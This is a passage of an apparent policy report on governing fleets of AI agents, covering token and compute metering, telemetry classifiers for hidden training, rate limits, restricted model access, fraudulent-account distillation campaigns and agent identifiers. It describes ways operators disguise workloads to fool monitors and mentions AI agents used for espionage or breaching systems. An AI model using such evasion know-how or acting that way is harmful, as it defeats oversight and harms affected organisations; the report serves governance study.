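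Enforcement under the older rules has been slow. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for records in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which was still under way in November 2026. A customer could run a fleet of AI agents for years before such a case ends.

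BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster thinks companies should comment mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. Raising the threshold would relieve smaller data centres but allow larger fleets.

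## Metering inference and verifying the reports

Any limit on inference depends on measuring it, and the company doing the measuring may have a reason to underreport. Model providers count tokens, and compute providers count chip-hours. An outsider can check parts of both counts, but confirming that a reported request is genuine is much easier than confirming that the report is complete.

### What each provider can measure

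Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock in May 2026 and found that all four count input and output tokens for billing. They also keep separate counts of reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer and which the customer may never see, and cached tokens, which are input that the provider can reuse from the KV cache.

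A token count for agents needs to include reasoning tokens, because counting only visible answers would miss most of the work of a model that reasons at length. It also needs to separate cached tokens from new ones, because treating them alike would greatly overstate the work of an agent that rereads the same context at every step. To convert tokens into compute, a regulator would also need to know how many active parameters the model has.

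Compute providers see chip-hours, network traffic and power use. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate compute from this data. One, the theoretical estimate, requires only billing records and converts chip-hours into operations at an assumed utilisation. For 750 H100s rented for 30 days, it gives about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations at full utilisation and 1.9 × 10²³ at 10%.

The empirical estimate uses readings from the hardware, such as counters of completed operations, memory traffic or power draw. It is more accurate but more intrusive, and power draw gives only a rough estimate because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

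### Why chip-hours do not reveal agents

A chip-hour is an hour of one chip's capacity, whatever the customer does with it. The 750 H100s from the worked example could be running 7,400 agents at 50 tokens per second or 740 agents at 500. The customer might also be training a model or leaving the chips idle, and the bill would be the same.

Network traffic is also an unreliable measure of inference, because an agent can generate heavy traffic by downloading videos or almost none by testing code on its own machine.

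Model providers can get closer to a count of agents. Because an agent's successive requests share most of their context, a provider could group requests that begin with the same long stretch of text. But agents in a fleet often start from identical instructions, and one agent can start a new context halfway through a job, so the count would still be an estimate.

### Telling training from inference

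Compute providers can learn roughly what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's data, because training and inference leave different physical traces. Inference passes text through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then writes the adjustments to memory. This keeps the memory busy but not the arithmetic units, so the chip's power draw briefly drops. A large training run also keeps thousands of chips working at a steady rate and exchanging data with each other, but exchanges little with the internet.

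Heim and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which classifiers distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, but they doubt that the accuracy would hold in real data centres. The 2022 researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, so the data was more uniform than real customers' work would be. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

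Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that identifies training from nine readings NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. They then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier. It recognised an average of 95.2% of training under disguises it had not seen before, but only 43% to 87% when the evader had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier.

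These readings suit a cloud company monitoring a tenant, because the company controls the software that collects them. An operator that owns its chips could forge the readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore used a probe that an inspector could own, clamped around the power cable of a single H200. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings.

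They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. Their classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule that checks for the drop in power.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another source of evidence for cases where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. The inspector runs test calculations on the chip and looks for delays, which suggest that the chip is busy with other work.

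Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The usual approach is to teach a detector to recognise training. Kimpson's detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

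That is a good result for one chip running a very small model, but at the same rate, 750 monitored chips would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. The method can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the declared work. Still, it supplies a kind of evidence that was missing in April, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

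All of these disguise tests looked for hidden training, because many proposed agreements would restrict training and allow inference. A limit on agent fleets would instead give operators a motive to pass inference off as training or scientific computing. Good results against hidden training do not show that a classifier would detect disguised inference.

Distinguishing kinds of inference is also harder. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that identifies families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy, but its measuring tool adds 12 to 53 times the original running time. Even a perfect classifier of this type would not identify a harmful fleet, because an agent repairing a website can do much the same arithmetic as one breaking into it.

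### Three ways to check a report

Suppose a model provider tells a regulator that a customer used 80 billion tokens last month. To check this figure, the regulator could use protected hardware to authenticate the counter, run some of the requests again, or demand a mathematical proof that the provider did the computation it claims.

**Attestation** relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area built into NVIDIA's H100 and many recent AMD and Intel processors. When the metering program starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If the fingerprints match, the operator has not altered the program, and the regulator can trust the token counts that the program signs.

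Attestation doesn't multiply the arithmetic, because the chip runs the model only once. The extra work comes mainly from encrypting data that moves in and out of the protected area. None of the four providers Ansari studied offered attestation for requests to hosted models, although the underlying hardware is on the market. He expects they could offer it within two or three years if a regulator required it. A state with enough resources might still steal the signing keys or compromise the hardware.

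A simpler method is to re-run a sample of requests. The provider records each input and output, the model version and the random numbers the model used to choose words. Once the provider can no longer change these records, an inspector picks some at random, runs the same model on the same inputs and compares the results. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Re-running 1% of all requests adds roughly 1% to the compute bill.

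Honest runs of the same model on the same input do not always match exactly, because small rounding differences between machines can change a word, which then changes the words after it. *DiFR* (2025) is about checking inference despite this. An inspector has to allow some difference, but too much tolerance would let a provider substitute a slightly different model. The inspector also needs the model's parameters and customers' text, both of which are sensitive.

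A related method avoids repeating the whole computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate results by taking a fingerprint of them, then reveals a random sample for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. One check used about 3.4 megabytes of data, compared with 183 kilobytes for a full cryptographic proof from the older system zkLLM. But zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof for Llama-2-7B, a small model.

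**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a provider prove that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) does this separately for each layer, or stage, of the model's calculation. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the parameters. It then runs the model, fingerprints the data passing from each layer to the next, and produces a separate proof for every layer, so many machines can work on the proofs at once. The regulator checks that the parameters match the announced model, that each proof is valid, and that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

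The time needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. *DiFR* mentions a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (November 2026) needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a faster chip. *Sable* does not yet hide the model's parameters. The paper compares it with FlashProve, which does hide them and needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter on an H100.

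At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take 0.056 seconds to prove a token from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Proving every token the 750-chip pool generates would require about 21,000 more chips, or 28 times the pool itself. Proving a random 1% would require about 210. Spot checks by zero-knowledge proof are therefore becoming conceivable, but FlashProve was tested on texts of only 1,024 tokens, and agents' longer texts would take more computation per token to prove.

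| Method | What it can confirm | Extra computing | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An approved program did the counting | Mostly encryption | Trust in the chip maker; model providers do not yet offer it |
| Re-running a sample | The sampled outputs came from the stated model | About 1% to check 1% of requests | Inexact matches; the inspector sees the model and customers' text |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated model produced the output | About 28 times the pool to prove everything, by the estimate above | Cost, especially for long contexts |

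None of these methods reveals work that the operator leaves out of the report. A company could meter 700 chips honestly and run a secret fleet on another 50. To find it, an inspector would need a reliable list of the company's chips and independent evidence of what each one was doing.

A regulator could roughly check a provider's reported token count by estimating how many tokens its chip-hours should produce and asking about any large shortfall. But plausible utilisation ranges from 5% to 30%, so a provider that ran its chips at 30% and claimed 10% could hide two-thirds of its output. Power readings or chip counters could narrow that range, if the regulator could trust them.

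### Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits, for example by capping or suspending an account. He used academic papers and the four providers' documentation to rate how ready each mechanism was, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

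| Rating | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Token counts, reasoning-token counts, rate limits |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Attested inference; classifying requests by which parts of the model they use |
| Needs five to ten years of research | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware certificate for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

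"Deployable now" here means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The mechanism may still fail to satisfy a regulator or resist an opponent. Token metering, for example, counts as deployable even though a regulator cannot independently check the numbers.

Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who retrains the model. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Attestation, signed records of tool calls and rate limits gave partial protection against such a deployer, and the other seventeen mechanisms were inadequate.

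These are one author's judgements. A second rater independently assessed the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but weighting the disagreements differently lowers it to 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few for either score to be reliable.

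The second rater also assessed only readiness, so the adversary ratings rest on Ansari alone. This makes the exact tally of thirteen, three and none less reliable, but his main conclusion about states is still convincing. A state that runs its own model on its own chips sends no requests to a commercial provider, so the provider has nothing to count, filter or suspend.

### Looking for abuse in patterns of computation

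A provider that cannot read its customers' prompts could look for unusual activity, such as a sudden jump in token use or thousands of similar attempts at one task. Goemans and colleagues think this could work in principle for misuse that needs a lot of inference, such as searching code for security flaws. But they doubt that such misuse needs enough inference to stand out to a cloud provider, now or in the future.

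The port of Bun used far more tokens than any of AISI's hacking attempts, which supports that doubt. An alarm based on token use would flag the software engineers before the hackers.

Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag honest customers, because abusers are rare. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an abuser, and that the detector flags 99% of abusers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 99 of the 100 abusers, but also 9,999 honest customers:

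| | Abusers | Honest customers | Abusers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Accounts with one alarm | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| Accounts with a second, independent alarm | 98 | 100 | About 49% |

These assumptions are generous. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, and its task was easier because it had to recognise training, which differs physically from inference. At a 3% false-alarm rate, only about one in 300 flagged accounts would belong to an abuser.

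The last row of the table shows why Goemans and colleagues find these techniques most promising in combination. They suggest that a provider might inspect selected logs when inference spikes, no verified purpose explains the spike, and a dangerous-content classifier raises a warning at the same time. The improvement to 49% assumes that the two alarms' errors are independent, but a legitimate security tester might set off both by running many attempts and writing about ways to break into systems.

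An alarm based on computation alone is too weak to justify suspending an account, since about 99 out of 100 suspensions would affect innocent customers. It could justify a milder step, such as asking the customer to confirm its identity. If reviewing a flagged account took half an hour, the 10,098 accounts with one alarm would take about 5,000 hours, compared with about 100 hours for the 198 accounts with two.

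### Privacy and reporting only totals

Chip-hours and token counts reveal little about what a customer wrote, but more detailed records can reveal a lot. To tell coding from other tasks, Ansari's request classifier would log which of a model's specialised parts, called experts, handled each request. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from which experts handled it, and other research that recovered a model's parameters from physical signals. A detailed log or a recording of a chip's power draw may therefore need the same protection as the prompts.

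Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

A regulator that needs only a total could avoid much of this. To enforce a monthly token limit, an attested program at the model provider could add up each customer's tokens and, at the end of the month, sign a statement showing only whether the total exceeded the limit. The regulator would learn only which customers exceeded it. Heim and colleagues describe the basic principle that protected hardware can share the result of a check without revealing the code or data behind it. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use.

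This design still depends on identity checks to catch a customer who splits work between providers. The signed total would also cover only requests that passed through the attested program.

A usage total is enough to enforce a limit on quantity but not to investigate an alarm. To learn whether a flagged customer is attacking computers or testing their security, investigators have to examine the prompts or the agents' actions, if a record still exists. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but lets some customers choose to have none kept. For those customers, investigators might have only the totals.

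## Quotas, prices and restricted access to models

Model providers count tokens for billing and use the same counts to cap each customer's rate of use and spending. They also decide who may use their strongest models. Providers introduced most of these limits to prevent overload and unpaid bills, but the limits also affect how large a fleet of agents a customer can run.

### How a rate limit works

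Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a method called the token bucket, a name from network engineering, where a "token" was a permit to send data. The bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a fixed maximum, so a customer cannot save up a month of unused capacity. Each request draws tokens from the bucket, and if too few are left, the provider rejects the request and usually tells the customer how long to wait.

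**most tokens in t minutes = size of the bucket + refill rate × t**

With a bucket of 2 million tokens and a refill rate of 2 million a minute, a customer that has been idle could use 4 million tokens in the first minute and 2 million in each minute after that. A smaller bucket prevents such bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

In December 2026, Anthropic's limits for its model Claude Opus 5.5 compared as follows with the limits in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

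| Tier | Tokens per minute | Requests per minute | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | 2 million new input, 400,000 output | 4,000 | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | 5 million new input, 1 million output | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | 10 million new input, 2 million output | 13,000 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI Tier 1 | 500,000 | 500 | $100 |
| OpenAI Tier 5 | 40 million | 15,000 | $200,000 |

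An agent that writes 50 tokens per second but spends 60% of its time waiting for tools produces 1,200 tokens a minute. A limit of 2 million output tokens a minute therefore supports about 1,670 busy agents:

**2,000,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 1,670**

The fleet may reach the limit on requests or new input first. If each request produces 150 tokens and includes 27,000 tokens of input, as in Artificial Analysis' coding sessions, an agent makes eight requests a minute, so the limit of 13,000 requests a minute allows about 1,600 agents. Anthropic does not count input read from the cache toward the input limit, but if only 90% of the input comes from the cache, that limit allows about 460 agents.

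OpenAI's Tier 5 limit of 40 million tokens a minute may support fewer agents of this kind, even though it is nominally 20 times as large. OpenAI estimates the size of a request from its number of characters, which suggests that cached text counts in full. If so, each agent uses about 217,000 tokens a minute, and the limit supports about 180 agents.

A customer can also spread its agents over several models. Anthropic sets a separate limit for each model or group of older models. At the Scale tier, the limits for models listed for general use add up to 17.6 million output tokens a minute, which would be enough for about 14,700 busy agents, although some would run on weaker models.

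Both companies also limit how quickly usage can grow. Anthropic lets a customer exceed its recent peak by a set amount each minute. OpenAI advises customers who reach 1 million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so going from 1 million to 40 million would take nearly two and a half hours. These rules protect the servers and give a provider some time to notice a fleet that appears suddenly.

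### Fast agents and slow agents

A limit on tokens per minute restrains bursts of work, while a cap on total spending restrains work that continues for weeks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens, $12.50 per million input tokens written to the cache and $1 per million read from it. The coding agent described above costs about 35 cents a minute, or $15,000 a month, if 97% of its input comes from the cache. A fleet of 180 such agents would reach the $200,000 cap in a little over two days, and at most 13 could run all month within it.

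Neither kind of limit does much to restrain agents that write slowly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on dating apps. The profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or 117 a minute. Even if each message took 500 tokens, including hidden reasoning, the operation would have used only 15% of the output that Anthropic now allows on Opus 5.5 at its Start tier.

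A cap on simultaneous sessions would restrain slow agents more directly:

| Limit | 1,000 fast agents | 1,000 slow agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or requests per minute | Slows or stops them | Little effect |
| Simultaneous sessions | Stops those above the cap | Stops those above the cap |
| Total spending | Stops them within hours or days | May not stop them for months |

Anthropic hosts agents for customers through a service called Managed Agents, which allows 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and environments. At that rate, a customer could open up to 18,000 sessions in an hour, and the published limits don't cap how many can run at once. Even a cap on sessions might not have stopped the dating operation, because one session can write for several fake people.

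Deployers can set lower limits for themselves. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports on research by the security company Forcepoint, which found that one simple request to an agent can set off hundreds of further operations. Forcepoint recommends a separate budget for each access key, user and team. It sells security products, but a badly configured agent can cause this problem without an attacker. Some spending limits may not cover all agent activity. Anthropic warns that a limit on a customer's default workspace might not count or stop Managed Agents sessions, although the organisation-wide limit does both.

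### Who gets higher limits

OpenAI automatically moves customers to tiers with higher monthly spending limits as they pay more. A customer who has paid $250 can spend up to $5,000 a month, and one who has paid $1,000 can spend up to $200,000. Anthropic also considers the customer's usage history and account standing, and it may start new organisations below its standard limits to prevent fraud. Customers who need more than $200,000 a month negotiate with Anthropic's staff.

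A good payment record shows that a customer can pay, but it is weak evidence of what the customer's agents do. The limits also change with the companies' capacity. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded that OpenAI had raised its lowest paid limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic's top standard tier then allowed 2 million input tokens a minute, a fifth of what it allows now. Companies that raise their limits this quickly are probably not trying to keep fleets small.

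### Verified users and restricted models

Companies vet users more closely before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It then added further levels of verification and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive with security work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of OpenAI Daybreak.

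OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and to set up stronger account security. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* adds that applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely before deciding whether to approve them.

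An approved user can switch on "reduced refusals", which make the model more willing to help with security tasks. According to OpenAI, a program using GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model, gets the standard safeguards unless it requests this setting. Approval therefore changes what the agents will do, but none of the listed criteria concern the size of the fleet.

OpenAI applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra. In its September 2026 launch announcement, it said that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, that paying customers would get it within days, and that Daybreak would later offer less restrictive cyber safeguards. A customer who has paid $5 can now use Astra at 500,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

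Keeping a model off general sale restricts every use of it, including harmless ones. OpenAI's approach lets more people use a strong model, but it depends on the model refusing harmful requests. Refusals are a weak barrier against a well-organised fleet of agents, as GTG-1002's use of Claude Code for espionage showed.

The Cato Institute, which opposes most identity requirements for AI, accepts them when a company gives a small group early access to its most capable systems. The companies decide who gets this access. No US law sets the conditions, so an applicant who is refused mostly has to rely on the company to reconsider. This matters for independent security researchers, who may need the same tools as a large bank but have no institution to vouch for them.

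### How companies suspend accounts

The mildest suspension occurs when a customer exceeds a rate limit, and it lasts for seconds. A customer that reaches Anthropic's spending cap loses access until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to raise the cap. Both suspensions are automatic and apply to the whole organisation, so one runaway agent can use up the capacity of all the organisation's other agents.

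Companies ban accounts for abuse. This is the right response when a criminal created the account, but the account may also belong to a victim. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that thieves copied login sessions from infected computers and used up the owners' limits. Anthropic ended the sessions, deleted saved payment cards and refunded the charges it could link to the theft. The owners kept their accounts, but anyone who did not remove the malware could have their next session stolen the same way.

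Stolen accounts also weaken identity checks, because the thief takes over the owner's verified name and good payment record. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced hijacked accounts to services that pool them and resell access cheaply. Stricter checks on new accounts could therefore make existing ones more valuable to steal.

### One customer behind thousands of accounts

The best evidence on split identities comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop other companies from copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to distil Claude.

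Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In one case, a network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

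In September 2026 Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts conducted nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

The accounts did not need to be very active. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. Anthropic says Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which is normal for one person. A per-account limit low enough to catch this would also have blocked most ordinary users.

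Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies needed accounts that appeared to belong to someone else, and enough of them to keep their access through repeated bans. Getting around rate limits was probably not the main reason for using so many accounts. Under Anthropic's current limits, a single Scale-tier account could conduct 3 million exchanges a day until it reached the spending cap, if the answers averaged less than 960 tokens.

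Anthropic says it found the campaigns by linking accounts. Some shared payment methods or became active at the same moments, and hundreds sent variations of the same prompt. Network addresses and information from other companies also helped identify the operators. This is encouraging for limits on a customer's total use, which also require linking accounts. However, copying a model takes many similar prompts, and a fleet doing varied work would leave a weaker pattern.

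Journalists have confirmed that Anthropic made these claims, but they have not confirmed the counts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the same figures for Alibaba and attributes them to Anthropic. The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that they and Alibaba later did not answer questions from CNBC. Anthropic competes with all four companies and supports export controls on China, so it has reasons to publicise the problem.

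Some support comes from a rival, OpenAI, which told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins, but that question concerns whether the copying was wrong and does not cast doubt on the number of accounts.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CNBC that stopping such networks completely was very hard but that slowing them was worthwhile. The figures are better evidence that the networks are hard to stop than that slowing them is worthwhile. Anthropic announced stronger detection in February, but the campaign it attributed to Alibaba a few months later was about nine times as large as the three earlier ones combined. Part of that increase may reflect better detection.

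Restricting access to the models seems to have worked better. Anthropic found no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It could have missed some, but an outsider would have trouble hiding among a small number of known customers.

### Who gets capacity when it is scarce

Customers who pay more get more reliable access. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers large companies capacity beyond their rate limits that stays available at peak times. OpenAI also charges double for faster answers from Astra and half price for work that can wait. During a shortage, a hospital's AI agents could therefore slow down while those of an advertising company that had paid in advance kept running at full speed.

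Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the period when everyone had access to much the same AI was over. He illustrated that period with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless man drink the same Coca-Cola. If a developer scales up inference tenfold instead of pre-training, every use of the model costs ten times as much. If inference increased 10,000-fold, an hour of human-level work that might have cost $1 would cost $10,000, so at first only rich organisations could afford it.

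Costs come down over time, as Ord acknowledges. At the 13-fold yearly decline in prices that Epoch AI found, work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. But in competitive work such as trading, litigation or cyber defence, the advantage comes from having better agents than an opponent has on the same day, and cheaper access to last year's agents doesn't remove it.

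Anti-fraud measures can add to the inequality. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most often. Some honest users of these routes are among the people least able to pay full price.

### Public computing and taxes on tokens

Governments can reduce the inequality by providing compute themselves. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips comparable to the H100. It could run about 54,000 agents at ten per chip, or about 7,600 at the 1.4 per chip that Artificial Analysis measured on the H200. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, enough for about a million agents at ten per chip. OpenAI's inference chips could already run more than eight times as many at the end of 2025.

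Chips alone do not give researchers access to the best agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not let outsiders download their strongest models. A public data centre can run only open-weight models or models its users have trained. A government could instead give researchers credit to buy tokens. That would get them better agents, but the money would go to the companies whose dominance the programme was meant to reduce. Those companies could also still refuse a researcher or change the usage limits.

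Taxes on inference are meant to share the gains from AI more widely. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an interview with Axios that governments could take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. Such a tax would add about $450 a month for the coding agent that costs $15,000 a month, and $30 for 100 long hacking attempts at AISI's average of $10 each. It could raise a lot of money across the industry, but few deployers would run fewer agents because of it.

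A fixed tax per token would distort prices more. At $1 per million tokens, it would add only 2% to the price of Astra's output but double the price of cached input, which takes little compute. The coding agent's bill would rise by about 60%, mostly because the agent rereads its own context. A tax based on compute would be fairer, although the tax authority would have to know the size of each model.

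Either tax would also miss companies that run fleets on their own chips, because they buy no tokens and earn no revenue from selling them. The tax would therefore fall on small deployers who rent access, but not on the largest owners of compute. Governments could tax the chips or their electricity use instead, but that would also affect training and scientific computing.

### Company limits and legal licences

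Company limits can take effect faster than regulation. A model provider can lower a limit or ban 5,000 accounts in a day, whereas the US rule on remote access gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. Providers can also turn away customers that the law may miss, such as Chinese companies that only buy tokens.

But providers can relax a limit just as quickly, and they lose revenue whenever they enforce one. Customers can also split their use between providers. A legal licence could apply to every provider at once and carry penalties for those that ignore it. It would also normally give refused applicants reasons and a way to challenge the decision. Licensing is slower, though, and a fixed number in a regulation may be out of date within a year if companies keep raising their limits fivefold.

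A law could let companies set their own usage limits and regulate how they apply them. It could require each provider to look for accounts under common control, to record who approved an unusually high limit and why, and to review refusals and bans when a customer objects. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out how identity checks designed for a few large training customers would work for many small, automated requests. Checking only customers who ask for more than a standard tier would keep the number of checks manageable, but it would miss a network of accounts that each send six requests a day.

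## Linking each agent to a responsible person

A model provider can tell which account paid for an agent's work, but the operator of the website where the agent acted usually can't, because it has only a record of the action, a network address and perhaps a user name. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as split between the victim, who knows what happened but not which provider to ask, and the provider, which holds the right record among millions but doesn't know which one to look for.

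When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it detected and contained the intrusion, but nothing in the attack traffic identified whom to contact. OpenAI separately noticed strange behaviour in one of its own tests, and the two companies established the source only when their investigations converged. Other victims have waited longer. An executive of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by OpenAI's agents.

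Investigators can trace individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works, but every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and a fleet can cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them.

### What an agent identifier contains

One remedy is to give each agent an identifier that others can check. The simplest version, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), would show only that some agent was involved. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) develop a fuller version with two parts. The first is a unique string that combines a code for the AI system with a code for the particular instance. The second is a set of attributes, or links to them. They suggest beginning with a description of the system and its test results, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any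 instances that started this one or were started by it.

The model provider would issue the ID when a customer opens a new session and send it whenever the agent contacts an outside service. Three kinds of fraud could make the ID worthless. An attacker could alter it in transit, which encrypted connections prevent, or forge one in the provider's name, which digital signatures prevent. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, and preventing that requires a cryptographic link between the ID and each thing the agent sends. Without these protections, a criminal could run a scam under a stranger's ID, and the stranger might lack the expertise to prove that the ID was misused.

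An agent's ID does not have to name anyone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats linking the agent to a person or company as a separate step, called identity binding, in which someone verifies the deployer's identity and then connects it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name and release it only under set conditions, such as a criminal investigation. Car number plates work similarly, since any witness can note the plate but only some authorities can look up the owner.

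Certificates could add claims about the agent, for example that a person regularly reviews its actions. A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that grants it. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

### One request from deployer to website

Suppose a travel company tells an agent to book hotel rooms in ten cities. The agent starts a sub-agent for each city, and one of them visits a Lisbon hotel's website. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) shows how the company could record the authority it gives the agent. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people log in to one service with an account from another or allow an app to read their calendar.

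The company first logs in to an identity provider, which issues a credential that states who the company is. It then registers its agent and gets a second credential, which describes the agent. Finally, the company signs a third, the delegation credential. This refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether the company has cancelled it. (Engineers call these credentials tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens a model writes.)

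When the agent starts the Lisbon sub-agent, it should pass on a narrower permission that covers only that city. The sub-agent shows this permission to the hotel's website, which checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry time, and stores the identifier with the booking. If something goes wrong, the hotel can trace the booking through the sub-agent and the agent to the company.

| Link | Where the record is | How the link can break |
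|---|---|---|
| Company to agent | The delegation credential | The company gives the agent its own password, so the two look the same |
| Agent to sub-agent | A narrower credential that names both | The agent shares its own credential, or uses a model provider that issues no IDs |
| Sub-agent to website | The website's log | The website doesn't ask, or the sub-agent browses as a person would |
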